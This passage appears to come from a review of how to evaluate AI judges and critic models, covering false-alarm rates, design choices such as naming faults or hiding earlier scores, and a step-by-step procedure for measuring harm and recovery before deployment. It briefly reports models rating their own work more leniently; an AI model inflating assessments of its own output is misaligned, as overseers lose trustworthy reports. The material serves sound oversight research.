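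Many benchmarks contain far more defects than a working system would. According to *SWE-Bench++* (2025), 93% of the items that Claude Sonnet 4 flagged while checking programming tasks were real problems, compared with 96% for human reviewers. But the model also flagged 61.5% of the sound items, twice the human rate. These figures imply that about 89% of the items were problematic. If only 2% were, and the model and the humans still caught the same share of problems and wrongly flagged the same share of sound items, about 3% of the model's flags and 6% of the humans' would be correct.

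A critic for forecasts has the same problem. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models a graph of past values and a forecast, and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. The best model scored an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for a human expert, and newer models did no better. The researchers had deliberately spoiled half of the forecasts. If the best model caught 88% of the bad forecasts and wrongly flagged 12% of the good ones, only 13% of its flags would be correct in a setting where 2% of forecasts were bad.

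### Which design choices have evidence behind them

Some design changes make a judge less likely both to accept wrong outputs and to reject correct ones, so developers often don't have to trade one error for the other. The evidence for these changes varies.

| Design choice | Grade | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside evidence | Tested directly | Whether useful evidence exists for the task |
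| Name the fault to look for | Tested directly | Faults that nobody thought to name |
| Hide earlier scores | Tested directly with misleading scores | The effect of hiding accurate ones |
| Use a fresh context | Tested directly, with weak results | Whether it beats one ordinary review |
| Use another model | Partly tested | Whether the two models make different mistakes |
| Keep the first answer unless a check confirms a stated error | Tested directly for code | Tasks where nobody can run a test |
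| Average instead of replacing | Tested in people, inferred for a model's revised scores | How similar the errors are |
| Tie each diagnosis to a different action | Mostly inferred | Whether the diagnosis itself matters |

Using outside evidence has the strongest support. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 search a whole code repository and run the code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Similarly, the quotations helped Jain and colleagues' raters by giving them something to judge besides the model's opinion.

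Running tests can also show whether a criticism should change the verdict. When a judge in Jin and Chen's study rejected a program and proposed a fix, a filter tested both versions. It accepted the original if both versions passed and behaved the same, or if only the original passed. It kept the rejection if only the fix passed. If both failed, the judge could try again, using the failed tests as feedback. On HumanEval, the share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, averaged over five models, but the share of buggy programs accepted rose slightly for most models.

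The filter used the benchmark's own tests and others that GPT-4o generated. A developer who already has good tests could run them on the original program without asking a judge, so the result is better evidence for the value of tests than for the value of critique. Telling a model to keep its answer unless it finds a clear contradiction is a weaker safeguard. In Zhang's experiments, described earlier, average accuracy still fell with that instruction.

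The clearest test of naming the fault comes from finance. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, had models check backtests, which estimate how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. Each of the 48 flawed backtests had a clean twin that differed in one detail. These are DeepSeek V4 Flash's results when it read the code:

| Prompt | Flawed backtests caught | Clean backtests wrongly flagged |
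|---|---|---|
| Look for any flaw | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Check for eight named flaws | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| The same, with a reminder that clean backtests are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Naming the flaws improved both rates, so it did more than make the model stricter or more lenient. The reminder removed DeepSeek's remaining false alarms, but GPT-4o mini still flagged 38 clean backtests with the same prompt. Giving DeepSeek the role of a "skeptical reviewer" added five false alarms and caught no more flaws, since it was already catching all of them. However, the list included every planted flaw, and a real backtest might have one that isn't on it. Naming the specific bias also worked better in the earlier experiments on biased judges.

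*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. At the AAAI-26 conference, a critic model checked AI-written reviews for specific problems, such as offensive language or details that revealed the authors' identities. People then inspected every review it flagged. This keeps false alarms from having automatic consequences, but inspecting only the flagged reviews can't reveal problems the critic missed.

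Hiding earlier scores from the judge is a sensible default, because Kapetanovic and colleagues found that wrong labels blocked corrections and that warnings didn't reliably help. They also point out that earlier scores can help human raters when individual ratings are noisy. A pipeline can still use an earlier score by combining it with the judge's score afterwards.

The same reasoning supports averaging. In Jain and colleagues' study, taking a majority vote of several people raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Averaging a model's original and revised scores may help less, because they are likely to share more of their errors. If a test has shown that a score is wrong, the pipeline should replace it, since averaging would keep part of the error.

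The evidence that a fresh context improves review is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviewing in a new session scored an F1 of 28.6%, significantly better than a second review in the session that had produced the work (21.7%). But its advantage over a single review in that original session (27.1%) could easily be chance. Even in a new session, the model found only about 1.4 of the five errors on average. Song had earlier reported a clear advantage over a single review, but withdrew the claim after excluding a run whose records could not be confirmed as genuine model output.

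A different model may be less lenient than the one that wrote the output, since the models in *Self-Attribution Bias* inflated their ratings less for work attributed to another model. But a critic weaker than the judge can still give bad advice, as some of the earlier results on trained critics showed.

Jain and colleagues' work supports treating uncertain cases differently. They accepted the fact-checking model's verdict when its confidence score was high and otherwise used a majority vote among people. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people saw the model's evidence. Their method did not diagnose what was wrong in the uncertain cases. In the conflict-forecasting study, choosing an instruction by the type of uncertainty was not significantly better than choosing one at random.

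A diagnosis is more likely to be useful if it determines what new information to get. For example, a model could search for a missing source, run a test for a suspected bug, or ask the user about an unclear requirement. This is an inference from the benefits of outside evidence. A direct test would compare actions chosen to fit the diagnosis with the same actions assigned at random.

### Measuring harm and recovery before deployment

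A team can test a reflective step on past outputs whose correct verdicts it knows. It should measure flips separately for defective and good outputs, because a test set usually has a different mix from the outputs the system will check in use. Let $r$ be the share of defects that the judge catches at first and $f$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. After reflection, these become

$$r'=r(1-H_d)+(1-r)R_d$$

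$$f'=f(1-R_g)+(1-f)H_g$$

Here $H_d$ and $R_d$ are the harm and recovery rates on defective outputs, and $H_g$ and $R_g$ are the rates on good ones. In the invented example, the catch rate could rise from 70% to 85% because the judge corrects half of its misses and changes no correct verdicts on defects. The same rise could also happen if the judge corrects 73% of its misses but withdraws 10% of its correct warnings. It would then let through 14 defects it had already caught, which is a serious problem if they are the dangerous ones.

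If the example's judge made no flips in the opposite direction, its overall recovery rate would be $30/550$, or 5.5%, and its harm rate $980/9{,}450$, or 10.4%. The break-even condition for accuracy would rule out the prompt. That condition gives every flip the same weight, so a team with unequal costs has to add them separately. The following procedure does this:

1. **Collect labelled cases.** Use defects that occurred naturally where possible, along with good outputs that closely resemble them. The people who label the cases should not see the judge's verdicts. A random sample of 1,000 outputs with a 2% defect rate would contain about 20 defects. The two judges in the example would catch about 14 and 17 of them, too small a difference to be informative, so the sample needs extra defects.

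2. **Set the costs first.** Decide how many false alarms one caught defect is worth before seeing any results. Keep some cases aside for a final test, since trying several prompts on the same cases will make the winner look better than it is.

3. **Run the right comparisons.** Give the same cases to the plain judge, the plain judge a second time, and the reflective judge. The repeated run shows how many verdicts change by chance. Include a majority vote of several plain verdicts that uses about as much computation as reflection.

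4. **Count each kind of flip.** Record whether each output is defective, along with the verdicts before and after reflection. Count false alarms per good output as well as the share of flags that are wrong. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags on 15 clean machine-learning papers from 12 to 9. The share of its flags that were false still rose from 9% to 13%, because the prompt also reduced the total from 131 to 69.

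5. **Report the uncertainty.** DeepSeek's result of no false alarms on 48 clean backtests is consistent with a true rate of up to 7.4%. That would mean about 725 false alarms among the 9,800 good outputs in the example. It takes roughly 300 good cases without a false alarm to put the upper limit near 1%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections for each item on the judge's checklist, with intervals that account for several answers to the same question.

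6. **Apply the real defect rate and costs.** Multiply the changes in the catch and false alarm rates by the numbers of defective and good outputs expected in use. Adopt the prompt if the extra defects caught are worth more than the extra false alarms and computation, then confirm the result on the cases set aside.

7. **Test the people too.** If a critic will advise human reviewers, compare their decisions with and without it. Include good outputs and cases where the critic is wrong, and repeat the test once the reviewers have had practice.

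8. **Test again after changes.** *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends running a new judge on a fixed set of cases before using it. If its scores are only uniformly higher or lower, the team can adjust them. If it ranks the cases differently, the team has to score earlier outputs again, and if it can no longer tell good from bad, the team shouldn't use it. Once the system is running, people should also inspect a random sample of the outputs it accepts, since the defects it misses will be among them.
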